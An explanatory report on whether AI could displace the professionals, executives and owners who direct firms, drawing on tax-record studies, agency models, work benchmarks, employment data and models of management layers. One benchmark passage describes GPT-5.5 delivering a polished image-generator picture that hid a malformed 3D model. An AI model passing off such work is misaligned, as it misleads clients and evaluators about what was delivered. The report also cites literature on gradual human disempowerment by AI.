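# Would AI displace the professionals, executives and owners who direct firms?

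## Who directs firms, and three ways they could be displaced

Directing a firm means deciding what it makes, whom it hires, what it charges and where it invests. Artificial intelligence (AI) can already do some of the work behind those decisions. Whether it would displace the people who make them depends a good deal on which group they belong to. Professionals, such as lawyers, engineers, analysts, doctors and consultants, sell expert knowledge. Executives are the chief executive and other senior managers who set a firm's direction. Founders start firms and often stay to run them. Investors provide money in return for a claim on the profits, usually as shares. Founders and investors together are a firm's owners.

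Professionals, executives and owners earn their incomes from different sources. A salaried engineer is paid for labour and stops earning when the work stops. The same is true of most executives, though they often receive part of their pay in shares. A shareholder who takes no part in the business earns a return on assets, through dividends and rising share prices. A founder who still runs the firm typically earns business profit, which is harder to classify because it combines labour and asset income. Part of it is a return on the money in the firm, and part is a return on the founder's human capital, meaning skill, knowledge and contacts that earn income only while their holder works. One person can also belong to several groups. A partner in a law firm sells expert work, helps to manage the firm and owns part of it.

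### How much business profit depends on the owner's work

In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) linked the tax records of 11 million American firms to their owners for the years 2001 to 2014. These were "pass-through" businesses, private companies and partnerships that pay no corporate income tax because their profits go on the owners' tax returns. At the top of the income scale, the owners of these businesses far outnumber the executives of listed companies and earn far more in total. In 2014 more than 69% of the top 1% of earners, and more than 84% of the top 0.1%, had some pass-through income. A typical firm owned by the top 0.1% had $20 million in sales and 100 employees, such as a car dealership or a large law firm.

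Tax returns do not show how much of the profit is really pay. Owners of pass-through firms have a reason to report pay as profit, since they usually owe less tax on profit than on wages. When about 157,000 companies switched from the ordinary corporate form to a pass-through form, their wage bills immediately fell by about 2.3% of sales and their profits rose by 1.7%.

Smith and colleagues therefore studied how profit changed when the owner's work disappeared. They found 765 firms in which an owner under 65, with at least a fifth of the firm and an income above $1 million, died between 2005 and 2010. They compared each one with similar firms where no owner had died, matching on industry, sales, legal form and the owner's age and income. Until the deaths, profits in the two sets of firms had moved together. Four years later, the firms that had lost an owner were earning $20,591 less a year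 for each worker they had employed beforehand. The comparison firms averaged $38,401, so the drop was about 54%. The owners who died had held 65.7% of their firms on average, so scaling the figure up to the loss of all the owners' work gave a fall of 82%.

A sudden death also disrupts a firm, and that disruption alone might explain the fall. So they repeated the comparison on 5,312 firms whose owners stopped drawing wages after at least four years, which they interpreted as retirement. The fall was 83% after the same scaling. Deaths of owners aged 75 or over, who are less likely to be managing the firm, had no detectable effect on profit.

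Part of the 82% fall in profit is the salary of the hired manager who takes over, so the figure does not mean that the firms became four-fifths less productive. Earlier studies, which mostly compared one chief executive with a successor, put the effect on operating profitability at between 10% and 25%. The scaling is also rough. For retiring owners with half the firm or less, it gives a fall of 140%, which is too large to be a share of profit. The estimates range from 60% to 92% across income groups, and Smith and colleagues chose three quarters as a round number.

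Even so, if three quarters of pass-through profit counts as income from work, 67% of Americans who make more than a million dollars a year live mainly from work, compared with 35% if only wages count. By Smith and colleagues' count, more than 70% of these "human-capital rich" are under 60, so many of them have years of earning ahead.

This makes many rich people vulnerable in the same way as workers. Take a consultant whose firm earns $2 million a year because few others can do what she does. If her competitors could rent an AI system that did it as well, clients could go somewhere cheaper, and her firm's profit would shrink even though she still owned every share. Selling the firm beforehand would not help much, since the buyer would get it without her. The extent of this vulnerability is uncertain, because Smith and colleagues count reputation, personal networks and even the ability to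 extract rents (income above what competition would allow) as human capital, and a system that matched the consultant's analysis would not thereby have her contacts. Their figures also describe billionaires less well than other rich people, because giant listed companies such as Amazon are outside the pass-through sector.

### Work, decisions and wealth

The consultant loses income from her work and keeps her shares. Other people could lose something different, and arguments about AI and the powerful often fail to distinguish three kinds of loss. Loss of work means AI does a person's job, so the job or its pay disappears. Loss of decisions means a person keeps the post or title, but AI in effect makes the choices. Loss of wealth means a person's assets shrink, fall as a share of all assets, or are taken away.

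One loss can happen without the others. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on inequality after very advanced AI, summarises an argument in which AI takes over all labour, including founders' labour, and gives everyone about equally good investment advice. Existing fortunes then all grow at the same rate, so founders lose their work but the rich keep their relative wealth. Taxes could also reduce investors' wealth even if people still made every decision in their firms. In April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed taxes on AI-driven returns and a public wealth fund, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026).

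Loss of decisions is the hardest to observe, because the person who loses them keeps the same title, office and signature. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may always overrule him. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If she knows enough, she picks the project she likes best. If only he does, she does better to accept his proposal than to risk a worse one of her own, provided their interests overlap at all. Her expected gain is EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of informing herself, where B is the profit from her own favourite project and α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of B she can expect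 from his favourite. The subordinate therefore effectively decides in a share (1 − E)e of cases. As an invented example, suppose a chief executive can properly judge one proposal in ten and relies on a system that finds its best option 95% of the time. The system then settles about 86% of decisions, although she keeps the right to make all of them. Overload and urgency both lower E. Aghion and Tirole had in mind human subordinates who look after their own careers and comfort; for software, α would have to reflect any gap between the system's objective and the executive's.

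Shareholders went through something similar a century ago. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described the separation of ownership from control in a 1932 book. Means produced the statistics, as *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited* (Bratton, 2020) notes, and had already set out many of them in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931). He defined ownership as having an interest in a firm, control as having power over it (in practice, the power to choose the board of directors) and management as running it. For example, a child who inherits a company owns it while a guardian controls it. Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American corporations at the end of 1929, with 58% of the group's wealth. People who owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11%. He admitted that many of these classifications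 were careful guesses. The largest shareholder in the Pennsylvania Railroad had about a third of one per cent of the stock. With ownership this scattered, shareholders could do little except sign their votes over to a committee chosen by the managers. Managers could still be removed, as they were at the Childs restaurant chain, where a minority of shareholders ousted them after they had allegedly tried to turn customers into vegetarians.

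### Four cases

A retired shareholder has no job to lose. If she holds a few hundred shares in a large listed company, she also has no real say in how it is run, because its managers already make the decisions. Only her wealth is at stake. An AI system that ran the company better than its executives do would make her richer, at least at first.

A chief executive who signs what software proposes can keep his salary, title and shares while losing control of the decisions. Whether he has lost it depends on what he would do with a bad proposal. He has real authority if he checks each proposal properly and approves 99 in 100 because they are good, but not if he approves the same 99 because he cannot follow the reasoning. An outsider cannot distinguish these cases from the approval rate alone.

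When a law firm dismisses a partner because AI can do her work, she also loses her say in the firm and her share of its profit. She keeps her savings, which may grow if she has invested them in companies that gain from AI. She is still poorer, because she has lost the fees she expected to earn over the next fifteen years, which may have been worth more than her savings. This report counts that as a loss of work, since she could not have sold those future fees or left them to her children. Her departure may have little effect on the firm. Smith and colleagues set their ownership threshold partly to exclude large law firms from the study of deaths, because such firms typically replace a departing partner with another, which hides what the first one contributed.

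A founder with special voting shares has more votes than her money alone would give her. In 1929 the Cities Service Company sold a million one-dollar preferred shares to H. L. Doherty & Co., each with twenty times the vote of a common share, and Means estimated that this small block gave virtual control over about a billion dollars of assets. Shares like these can stop other shareholders from removing a founder, but they don't help her judge an AI system's recommendations or protect the company from competitors. If she keeps every decision for herself and rivals with better systems take her customers, she will still control the company, but it will be worth much less.

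### The argument in five premises

Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, whether or not a person formally approves it. By that definition the chief executive who signs proposals he cannot judge has delegated. The argument that AI would displace the people who direct firms then needs five premises:

1. AI can do the work of professionals, executives and owners.
2. Firms that delegate decisions to AI do better than firms that do not.
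3. Competition spreads delegation, because firms that hold back lose ground to those that do not.
4. The people in authority, from boards to lawmakers, cannot or will not stop it.
5. Ownership does not protect the owners.

Some losses don't require all five. A firm can dismiss an analyst as soon as an AI system does the job more cheaply, without anyone at the top losing control. For executives across a whole economy to lose control of decisions, delegating to AI has to be profitable, competitors have to pressure firms to do it quickly, and boards and lawmakers have to allow it.

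Writers contradict each other on whether ownership would protect anyone. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that neither property nor shares in AI companies will save anyone, including billionaires. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) accepts that humanity might live as rentiers off an AI economy, but argues that this would not happen by default under competition. In contrast, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the narrower objection that a small fraction of people would still draw significant income from their assets even if wages disappeared.

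The premises can also hold for one group and fail for another. A retired shareholder does not live from work, so it hardly matters to her whether AI can do a lawyer's job. It matters a great deal to a junior lawyer, and the partners, who have the authority to stop the change, may profit from it. A chief executive with thousands of scattered shareholders answers to a board that could press him to delegate decisions to AI or forbid it, while a sole owner answers to no one inside the firm. Means's example was the Ford Motor Company, which Henry Ford and his family then owned entirely, and no shareholder could have made Ford hand his decisions to anybody. An owner in that position today could refuse to use AI for as long as the money lasted.

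## How much professional work AI can do, and what has happened to jobs

The first of the five premises, that AI can do the work of the people who direct firms, is easier to check for professionals than for executives or owners. Professionals produce contracts, spreadsheets, designs and code that other professionals can grade, and they are numerous enough for changes in hiring to appear in payroll records. There are three kinds of evidence. Exposure estimates give the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Tests on real tasks measure the quality of AI's output. Employment and pay data show whether firms have hired fewer people or paid them less. People often confuse these kinds of evidence, usually by presenting an exposure estimate as a forecast of job losses.

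### Why high exposure need not mean lost jobs

Researchers estimate an occupation's exposure to AI by assessing its tasks one by one. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024) sets out a widely used measure, in which a task is exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. This is a judgement about what the technology could do, and it leaves out how clients and employers would respond.

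In a hypothetical example, a lawyer who reviews supplier contracts for small businesses spends 30 hours a week reading and drafting, and 10 hours talking to clients and negotiating. If AI halves the time for reading and drafting, a week's contracts take her 25 hours instead of 40. A firm with eight such lawyers and no new business then needs only five. But the firm can also lower its fees. Many small businesses sign contracts that no lawyer has read, and if lower fees brought in 60% more contracts, all eight lawyers would be as busy as before. If the number of contracts doubled, the firm would have to hire. In all three cases, the share of each lawyer's work exposed to AI is the same 75%, the 30 hours of reading and drafting in her original 40-hour week.

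Her ten hours with clients also limit how many contracts she can handle. Even if AI did all the reading and drafting, she could handle at most four times as many, because each one would still need some of her time. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how strongly demand responds to a lower price and on whether the remaining tasks still need a person, and an exposure score doesn't measure either.

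### Two tests on real work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and, in each sector, the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. The researchers paid professionals, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product that the professional delivered. An average task takes an expert about seven hours, and at least three reviewers checked each one.

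To score a model, experts in the same occupation rank two or more unlabelled deliverables made for the same request. One comparison takes over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its work beats or ties with the professional's. In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1, from the AI company Anthropic, came first with 47.6%, and in a later update the top model reached about 74%. The scores are noisy, since two human experts agreed on a comparison only 71% of the time. Graders may also have guessed which work came from AI, because the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

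More recent ratings on these tasks compare models with each other instead of with people, so they can't be converted into a share of tasks won against lawyers or accountants. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses an Elo scale, as chess does, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, though the next two models were within the margin of error. The scale sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, at 1600, so the usual Elo formula predicts that Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with it.

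Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from whole freelance projects. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. They added a few dozen projects from elsewhere and, after cleaning, kept 240, including product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analyses. Each project has a brief, input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The mean time was higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few projects took over 100.

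Trained evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the index was published in October 2025, the best AI agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools) had an automation rate of 2.5%.

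The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved it, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Part of the increase may come from a better setup, in which each model had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 a project, not far below the $200 that a person charged for the median project. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so 15.8% is probably out of date.

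The failures are often visible only to someone who opens the files. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with photorealistic pictures of it. The picture looked good because GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, but the 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, and it put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate the human evaluators found. A client who relied on a quick look, or on another AI system, could also overrate the work.

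### Why the two tests disagree

The win-or-tie rate on GDPval was 74%, while the automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%. The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in 3D design, video and audio, where an agent has to operate graphical software and judge the result by eye or ear. Its projects are also longer, and its pass mark is different. GDPval compares the AI's work with a professional's, while the Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would pay for the AI's work. Beating the professional is the easier standard to meet when the professional's work was flawed, and the harder one when it was excellent.

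Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* puts more weight on differences in the instructions. GDPval's requests give the full context, whereas freelance clients write looser briefs. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed context from the requests, which supports this explanation. But the instructions can't be the full explanation, because Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files held enough information to complete the project.

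GDPval is more relevant to a law firm or a bank than the Remote Labor Index, which includes work that few lawyers do, such as animating advertisements. But both tests leave out much of what senior professionals do. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge or a firm's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require human interaction. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital job from end to end.

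The research group Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's review, also tested AI on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and made them find the context themselves. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards for human work. In February, AI had failed every task when a colleague tried to automate his own job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

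A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of a job. If a research plan meets two thirds of the requirements, somebody has to find and fix the remaining third, which may take almost as long as writing the whole plan. Epoch is also one small organisation whose staff study AI for a living. Still, its results fit the view of Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, but that in most jobs using a computer is just one task among many.

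### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability in hours of human work. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers first record how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, however long the model takes.

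In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would multiply it by ten in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's time horizon at 80% reliability is shorter than its 27-hour horizon at 50%, but it is a better guide to whether AI could replace a law firm associate. Few firms would keep an associate who failed at half of all 27-hour assignments. METR's tasks are also mostly software work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the sharing of METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Models are easier to train on work that a computer can check, because they can make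 many attempts and be rewarded for each correct one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that progress on tasks without such checks may not have sped up as much, though METR also sees improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

Measurement is also getting harder at the top of the scale. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones. The method does not work on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, because AI's success rate does not fall as those projects get longer. Agents finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe a piece of music. A consultant can therefore learn little from a 27-hour horizon in software about which 27-hour assignments in her own field AI could do.

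### Hiring and pay since ChatGPT

If AI were already replacing professionals on a large scale, employment in occupations exposed to it should be falling behind employment in other occupations. The best-known test for such a gap, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for American employers. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment in each by age, starting in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

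Studies have found little job displacement from AI at most ages. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the gap between young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations has grown. By June 2026, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81), compared with 15% lower by the same calculation in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

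The change seems to come mainly from fewer hires rather than more departures. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they mostly use it to complement their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. The 2026 revision also separates codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which is most of what a first-year analyst has, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

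Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) reached a similar result with different data in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. Seniority-biased change lowers demand for juniors relative to seniors within a firm. They used résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter once it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment fell relative to firms that had not adopted, mainly because adopters slowed their hiring, while senior employment did not fall. The main weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt, and a firm that recruits AI specialists may already have been planning to employ fewer juniors.

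In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Most employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and users saved about 3% of their time on average. The researchers compared workers who adopted chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged use with those that did not, and could rule out effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%.

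These results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work, and they mainly cover people who already had jobs. A firm that recruited fewer graduates but kept its staff on the same pay would show little change in such data. In the American data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see little change in base pay so far, but base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up much of what a senior banker or an executive earns.

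### The market for freelancers

Freelance markets should react sooner than payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a translator does not post a job. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a June 2026 working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts on Upwork between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models.

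Siddiq and Zhang also tested how well a freelancer's profile, education, job history and client ratings predicted who got hired. In the exposed categories, the combined predictive power of these signals fell by about 7.8% after ChatGPT's release, while the posted hourly rate became a better predictor. Clients cared somewhat less about who did the work and more about its price. This shift would threaten the consultant with the $2 million firm if it spread to her market, but the 7.8% drop is modest and most freelance contracts are far smaller than hers.

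The smallest contracts and the least experienced freelancers have fared worst. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Over 2025, postings fell by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. But the fall across the whole market is too broad to blame on AI without knowing whether clients also had less money to spend or moved to other platforms.

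Work involving AI is growing, but the evidence on pay is mixed. Huxiu reports that the number of generative AI and creative production contracts on Upwork rose 90% in a year, while average revenue per contract fell 13%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork from November 2026, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both findings can be true if AI projects pay more than others but less than they used to. OpenAI and Upwork have a commercial interest in good news about AI and freelancing.

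### Did AI cause the fall in junior hiring?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet answer this question definitively. Other explanations also fit the timing. ChatGPT appeared the year American interest rates began to rise steeply, which made expansion more expensive, and soon after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic.

In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that interest rates affect overall employment but see little evidence that they explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The gap remains when they control for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates, and it kept widening well after rates had peaked. Earlier overhiring doesn't explain the gap well either. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and exposed young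 workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, before falling below it.

Other checks weaken the case that AI caused the gap. Controlling for education shrinks it, so part of it may reflect a worse job market for young graduates in general. Some of the gap opened before many people used generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. After controlling for overall changes in each firm's hiring, the estimates keep the same direction but depend more on technical choices.

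Employers' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. According to the newsletter *Show me the money*, employers blamed AI for 40% of the job cuts in May 2026, a month in which the American economy added 172,000 jobs. A company has reason to blame AI whether or not AI is the cause, since investors may prefer a firm that is ahead with AI to one that has lost customers. Layoff announcements also miss the main change in the payroll data, which is that firms recruited fewer graduates.

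To separate these causes, researchers would need records of which firms use AI, for which tasks and since when, linked to their hiring and sales. If AI is responsible, junior hiring should fall after a firm starts using it, in the tasks it automates, and by more than at similar firms that don't use AI but face the same borrowing costs. If interest rates are responsible, hiring should recover as rates fall, even at firms that use AI heavily. If overhiring is responsible, the cuts should be deepest at the firms that had grown fastest in 2021, and should end once staffing is back to normal. If AI is only an excuse, a firm's AI spending and output per worker should not rise unusually around the time of the layoffs. Comparing people with the same education in the same firm would help with the graduate problem.

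No study has all of this. Hosseini and Lichtinger infer adoption dates from job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard know who uses AI, but their data end in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard that continues the ADP series. It will show sooner whether the gap widens, but not why. On present evidence, AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring, because the losses match the occupations where people use it to automate work, but it could explain only a little of the fall or most of it.

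### Adoption, profits and the missing effects

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that was unchanged. That figure includes tiny effects and relies on managers' own estimates.

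Shallow use largely explains why the economy has changed less than AI models have. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each saved a tenth of their working time, and nobody else saved any, the total saving would be 1.6% of all employees' working time, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. But use is deepening. Newsroom America, reposting research by OpenAI, reports that business users made 3.5 times as many requests per active user to OpenAI's most advanced models in November 2026 as in April.

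Even heavy users save less time than the test scores suggest. Someone has to explain the task, then check and correct the result, and the parts that AI cannot do come to take up most of the time, like the lawyer's ten hours with her clients. New technologies have also usually spread slowly. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because firms' procedures and culture, and sometimes the law, had to change.

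Savings may also go to customers instead of raising profits. If every law firm in a city drafts contracts twice as fast, clients can demand lower fees and the firms may earn no more than before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, a benefit that company accounts do not record. Flat profits are therefore weak evidence that AI is useless, but they also count somewhat against the second premise, that firms which delegate decisions to AI do better. So far most firms have used AI for tasks rather than decisions, and few can point to a gain.

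### Juniors, experienced professionals and partners

The job losses so far have fallen on people at the start of their careers. This pattern appears in American payrolls, résumé data and Upwork's entry-level postings, though AI's role remains uncertain. The damage may also outlast the hiring slump. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, so a graduate who cannot get a first job as an analyst does not become the experienced analyst employers still want.

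Experienced employees have not lost jobs on a comparable scale, and in some occupations they have gained them. AI may be raising the value of people who can judge its work, such as whether a contract it drafted is any good. Experienced freelancers are less secure, because the signals that set them apart from cheaper competitors now count for less. Huxiu describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to double her number of clients and raise her hourly rate by 20%, but this is only one case.

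There is hardly any direct evidence of how AI has affected partners' incomes. Payroll studies usually miss this income because it comes from profits. When a firm recruits fewer juniors, the partners keep the saved salaries until clients negotiate lower fees. Partners may lose income later if clients begin to use AI for work they now send to the firm. To detect such losses early, researchers would need partners' tax records for the years since 2022, like those Smith and colleagues used for earlier years.

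## What happens to layers of management

Several layers of managers usually separate a junior analyst from the chief executive of a large firm. These middle managers supervise other people but do not set the firm's direction. Experienced employees have mostly kept their jobs so far. But AI could make some managers unnecessary, even if it cannot do their jobs, because the people below them would need less help. How far this could go depends on why firms have layers.

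### Why firms have layers

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano gave a standard explanation for why firms have layers of management. Expertise is expensive to acquire, so a firm would waste money by training everyone to solve every problem. Instead, it hires workers who can solve common problems and pass the rest up to a manager who knows more. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy.

A manager's span of control, the number of people or AI agents she supervises, then depends on how many questions they bring her. In the version of the model that Ide and Talamàs (2023) use in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, each worker takes on one problem per period and can solve a share z of the problems that come up. The rest go to the manager. Each question takes up a fraction h of her period, whether or not she knows the answer, so n workers take up n × h × (1 − z) of it. If she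 has no time to spare, her span is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

Suppose answering a question takes a fifth of a manager's time in a period (h = 0.2) and workers solve half of their problems themselves (z = 0.5). Each worker then needs a tenth of the manager's time, so she can supervise ten. If AI helps workers solve 80% of their problems, each needs only 4% of the manager's time, and she can supervise 25. A firm with 100 workers now needs four managers instead of ten. The other six lose their jobs because workers bring managers fewer questions, even though AI cannot do the managers' work.

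Whole layers can disappear in the same way. If each manager can supervise ten people, a firm with 10,000 workers needs 1,000 managers to supervise them, 100 to supervise those managers, then ten, then one, which makes 1,111 managers in four layers. If each can supervise 25, the firm needs 400, then 16, then one, which makes 417 managers in three layers.

The example assumes that the firm keeps the same number of workers, that questions take as long to answer as before, that nobody has to check AI's answers and that managers only answer questions. Relaxing these assumptions changes the result considerably. If the manager has to check the extra 30% of problems that workers now solve with AI, and each check takes half as long as a question, her span rises only to 14 and the firm needs seven managers. Managers also spend a median of 40% of their time on tasks of their own, according to American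 data from the polling company Gallup, reported in Harter's *Span of Control*. A manager with only 60% of her time for questions could supervise six people in the original example, not ten.

Firms may also have layers of management for reasons other than answering workers' questions. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, review theories in which managers exist to monitor subordinates, and others in which having many layers motivates people by giving them promotions to work for. AI that answers workers' questions does not by itself replace either function.

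### Who gains when AI joins the hierarchy

AI can also become a worker or a manager. Ide and Talamàs model an economy in which people differ in the share of problems they can solve, while AI agents all have the same knowledge and are plentiful compared with people. Firms can rent an agent to work alone, to work under a human manager, or to manage and help human workers.

The effect on human managers depends on how much AI knows. If it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI, firms want more managers to supervise cheap AI workers, and the most knowledgeable human workers move up into management. Those who remain workers become less productive, because the best managers now supervise AI and the workers get help from managers who know less. If AI knows as much as someone who was a manager before AI, it can help workers more cheaply than a human manager can, and the least knowledgeable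 managers move down to routine work.

A manager's pay in this model can change abruptly. If h is still 0.2, each solved problem is worth 1, and AI can solve 80% of problems, an agent rents for 0.8, which is what it would produce alone. A manager who can solve 90% of problems can supervise 25 agents and raise the output of each from 0.8 to 0.9, so she earns 2.5, although she would produce only 0.9 alone. Once AI can also solve 90% of problems, she adds nothing to its output and her pay falls from 2.5 to 0.9. A manager who can solve every problem earns 5 in both cases, because she can add 0.2 to the output of each of 25 agents before the improvement and 0.1 to each of 50 after it.

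The most knowledgeable people gain from AI as long as it knows less than they do and helping each worker takes little enough time that managers can have large teams. Ide and Talamàs find that even these people would lose if AI could solve every problem.

These results are for autonomous AI, which can do a job on its own. Non-autonomous AI can only advise, which changes who benefits. It helps the least knowledgeable workers solve problems they could not solve before, without competing with them for routine jobs. Because the AI agents cannot produce anything alone, some go unused, so their rental price falls to zero and the workers they advise keep more of the gain. The most knowledgeable people do less well than under autonomous AI, which would do routine work for them. Total output is also lower. A law that allowed AI only to advise would therefore reduce both inequality among workers and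 total output.

An obvious weakness of the model, when applied to real managers, is that it ranks everyone on a single scale, so whoever knows more can solve every problem that others can. A real manager may know less law than an AI system and still be the only one who knows why a client is unhappy. Ide and Talamàs also rule out unemployment in the main model by assuming there is always more work to do. In an extension with so many AI agents that work runs out, everyone who knows less than AI becomes unemployed, and those who know more handle the problems it cannot solve.

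### Checking AI's work

The AI in that model flags the problems it needs help with. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that AI sometimes gives a wrong answer that looks right. In this second model, the firm has people check everything the AI produces, and only someone who could have solved the problem can check the answer.

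The consequences depend on where in the hierarchy a firm uses AI. If AI does the workers' easier tasks, the workers have to check the results, so the firm hires fewer of them and wants them to know more. If AI helps workers with problems beyond their knowledge, their managers have to check its answers because the workers can't, and the firm can hire workers who know less. The firm can also hire less knowledgeable workers if it uses AI at the managers' level, either to answer workers' questions directly or to help managers answer them faster.

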